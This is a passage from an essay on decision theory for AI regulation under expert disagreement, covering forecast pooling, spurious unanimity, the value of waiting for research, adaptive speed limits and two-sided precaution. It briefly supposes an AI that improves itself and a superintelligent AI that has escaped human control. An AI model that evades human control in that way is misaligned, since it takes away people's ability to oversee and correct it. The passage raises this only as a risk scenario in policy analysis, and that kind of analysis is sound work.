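People also disagree about how much they would lose in a disaster. Suppose Ann puts the risk at 10% and would lose 1, while Bob puts it at 1% and would lose 100. A safeguard that is certain to prevent the disaster would cost each of them 2. Ann's expected loss is 0.1 and Bob's is 1, so both reject the safeguard. A planner who averages their probabilities (5.5%) and their losses (50.5) gets an expected loss of 2.8 and buys the safeguard.

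Other ways of combining opinions can create the same conflict. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995) proved that a planner who maximizes expected utility can't, in general, respect everyone's unanimous preferences when people hold different beliefs and values. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, explains that to do so the planner must ignore some people entirely. With only Ann and Bob, the planner would have to follow one and ignore the other.

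If a bet's result matters only to Ann, Bob is indifferent, so a planner who respects unanimity must accept the bet whenever Ann would. That means using Ann's probability of 10%. For a bet that matters only to Bob, the planner must use Bob's probability of 1%. The planner can use a single probability for both bets only by giving one person's interests no weight.

Nakamura also considers people who hold a range of probabilities and find some more plausible than others. The impossibility remains unless there is a probability that everyone considers most plausible. If Ann's most plausible figure were 10% and Bob's 9.9%, the planner would still have to ignore one of them. Letting experts report ranges therefore helps show their uncertainty but doesn't remove this problem.

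Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) asked whether a planner should always respect unanimity. In their example, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel because each expects to win. The men agree only because at least one of them is wrong. Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity.

Ann and Bob could similarly agree to a bet in which Bob pays Ann 100 if the disaster happens, Ann pays Bob 5 if it doesn't, and each pays a fee of 1. By their own probabilities, Ann expects to gain 4.5 and Bob expects to gain 2.95. Both want the bet, although together they are certain to lose 2. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes supporters and opponents of an amendment who all back a two-thirds voting rule because each side thinks it has more than two-thirds of the votes. Both sides of the AI debate might likewise support a new agency because each expects the agency to agree with it.

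Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argue that the planner has to respect unanimity only when people agree about the relevant probabilities. They show that, under this weaker condition, the planner should use a weighted average of people's values and a weighted average of their probabilities. This is another argument for linear pooling, and it allows the planner to buy the safeguard that Ann and Bob both reject.

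Whether the planner should buy the safeguard depends on what the losses of 1 and 100 mean. If they are the amounts Ann and Bob would each lose, the average loss is 50.5 whoever is right about the probability, and 2.8 is a reasonable estimate of the average expected loss. But if they are rival estimates of the same loss, the planner should average the two expected losses, as in the earlier example of forecasters who disagreed about both the probability and the loss. That gives 0.55, so the planner should reject the safeguard.

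Doubt can also be spurious. Kurata and Nakamura imagine two politicians who are considering a reform. In one state of the world, the first gains 30 and the second loses 70. In the other, the outcomes are reversed. Both politicians think the chance of either state could be anything from 20% to 80%. Neither can conclude that the status quo is better, because the reform gives each of them an expected gain of 10 if the state that favours them has an 80% chance. Yet their combined loss from the reform is 40 in both states.

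Kurata and Nakamura therefore require the planner to respect shared doubts only when people have the same tastes about the outcomes. They show that if we take one probability from each person's set, the planner's set must include some weighted average of them, and this must hold for every such combination. Suppose sceptics put the risk at 0% to 1% and worried experts put it at 10% to 30%. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 5% to 15.5%, which meets the condition. With that range, a planner using the worst-case rule would choose moderate rules in the three-policy example.

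### Waiting and learning

Disagreement can also be a reason to delay a decision. Suppose research would show which of the three experts is right before the government had to choose a policy. With equal weights, the expected cost would be (0.1 + 3 + 18)/3, or 7.0, compared with 8.7 for adopting moderate rules now. The government should therefore be willing to pay up to 1.7 for the research.

A single pooled probability isn't enough to calculate this value. If all three experts had said 11%, the linear pool would be the same, but there would be no disagreement for research to resolve. The research is also worth nothing to an expert who is certain of their own forecast. Surveys should publish the full set of forecasts, partly because the pooled probability doesn't show how much the experts disagree.

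Waiting for research to settle the disagreement is riskier if some of the danger comes first. The next table assumes that research eventually shows which expert is right, and that rules adopted later cost the same but can reduce only the remaining danger. It also assumes that moving from moderate to strict rules costs 5, the difference between their separate costs.

| Share of the danger that comes before the answer | Wait, then choose | Moderate rules now, strict later if needed | Moderate rules permanently |
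|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.3 | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 20% | 8.2 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| 40% | 9.4 | 8.6 | 8.7 |

Waiting is best if less than about 12% of the danger comes before the government learns which expert is right. Above that, the government should adopt moderate rules now and tighten them if the most worried expert turns out to be right. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes a similar pattern in climate policy. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and a risk of fast, irreversible change favour early action.

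These figures favor waiting because they are based on the assumption that an answer will come. If it never does and the government keeps waiting, the expected cost is 11.0, the same as doing nothing. Resolving the best short-term questions in the FRI project seemed likely to narrow the disagreement only slightly, so expecting an answer within a few years seems optimistic.

Irreversible costs can favour waiting as well. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of companies deciding whether to adopt AI, explains that they should generally expect more than a small profit before making an investment they can't undo, because committing now gives up the chance to learn first. A small pilot lets them learn without committing fully. The same reasoning applies to regulation that would permanently close laboratories or drive researchers abroad, while a temporary licensing trial would be easier to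 reverse.

A government can tighten rules later only if it has the capacity to write and enforce them. *Radical Optionality* argues for building that capacity now, on the assumption that AI as important as the agricultural or industrial revolution could arrive within ten years. This makes sense for someone who accepts the assumption, and if the capacity is cheap, it could be worthwhile even for someone who thinks such AI is fairly unlikely to arrive that soon. It is less attractive to people who fear that a government with the power to restrict AI will use it too readily.

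The value of delaying AI depends on whether anyone learns to make it safer in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who promises both a cap on the monthly chance of catastrophe and a maximum delay of 12 months. Without further safety research, the most advanced model in Gan's scenario would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers must halve the danger about 5.8 times. This would take about 17 months even if the developer devoted all its computing power to safety. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so with the maximum delay the regulator has at most 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the regulator can't keep both promises.

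Gan then considers a developer that first does only safety research, then follows its normal development path while using spare computing power for safety. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to keep both promises, the plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgment, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Using the model therefore means replacing a disputed estimate of extinction risk with a disputed estimate of research productivity, although experiments might tell us more about the latter.

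Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator who learns both as time passes and as a technology expands. Expansion is irreversible, and the developer may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to society. They prove that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on expansion that rises as evidence accumulates, gives the best worst-case guarantee. A developer who expands more slowly than the cap allows preserves the option to stop if bad news arrives, which also benefits society. The speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. The worst-case rule can otherwise lead a regulator to make plans and then break them.

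The result is less useful when experts disagree, because the regulator and the developer start with the same probability that the technology is dangerous, and the regulator uses it to set the speed limit. A government advised by FRI's concerned and sceptical groups would have to pool their forecasts, or choose between them, before it could calculate the speed limit.

### Precaution in both directions

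Decision rules that guard against the worst case don't automatically favour regulation, because regulation can have terrible results too. Grossi describes a scenario in which a warning incident leads people to stop funding AI research, but a powerful AI emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself. Methods for controlling AI would be out of date by then, so the attempted ban would have increased the danger.

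Suppose a fourth expert joins the panel, thinks strict rules could backfire, and puts the risk at 3% without rules but 40% under strict rules. Strict rules could now lead to a loss of 46 (6 + 40), so the worst-case rule switches to moderate rules, where the loss is at most 22. If another expert thinks moderate rules could also backfire and raise the risk to 35%, their loss could reach 36, and the worst-case rule switches to doing nothing, where the loss is at most 30. Anyone who can add a bad enough scenario to the list can decide the outcome. A cautious government therefore needs some standard for which scenarios to take seriously, and that standard would probably have to be a rough judgment of how likely they are.

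Linear pooling copes better with these additions because each new scenario counts in proportion to its weight. With equal weights on the original three experts and the one who thinks strict rules would backfire, the expected costs are 9.0 for doing nothing, 7.3 for moderate rules and 19.3 for strict rules. Reducing the new expert's weight from 25% to 1% gives 11.0, 8.7 and 10.8, so moderate rules are still best.

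In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they think it needs a stronger justification than a response to proven harm, especially when less restrictive options exist. They would rather make society better at withstanding attacks, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and improving security at hospitals and power grids. These measures may do little against a superintelligent AI that has escaped human control, so preferring them depends partly on thinking this danger is small.

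People can support a policy without agreeing on the probability of disaster if its other benefits are large enough, which may be true of cheap disclosure laws. If moderate rules also prevented ordinary harms worth 1, they would be better than nothing at any positive risk of disaster. Opponents in the AI debate can agree on such policies. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) describes substantial agreement on near-term policy between people who expect very different futures from AI. But even if strict rules had the same side benefit, they would be better than moderate ones only at a risk above 16.7%, and the three experts disagree about whether the risk is that high.
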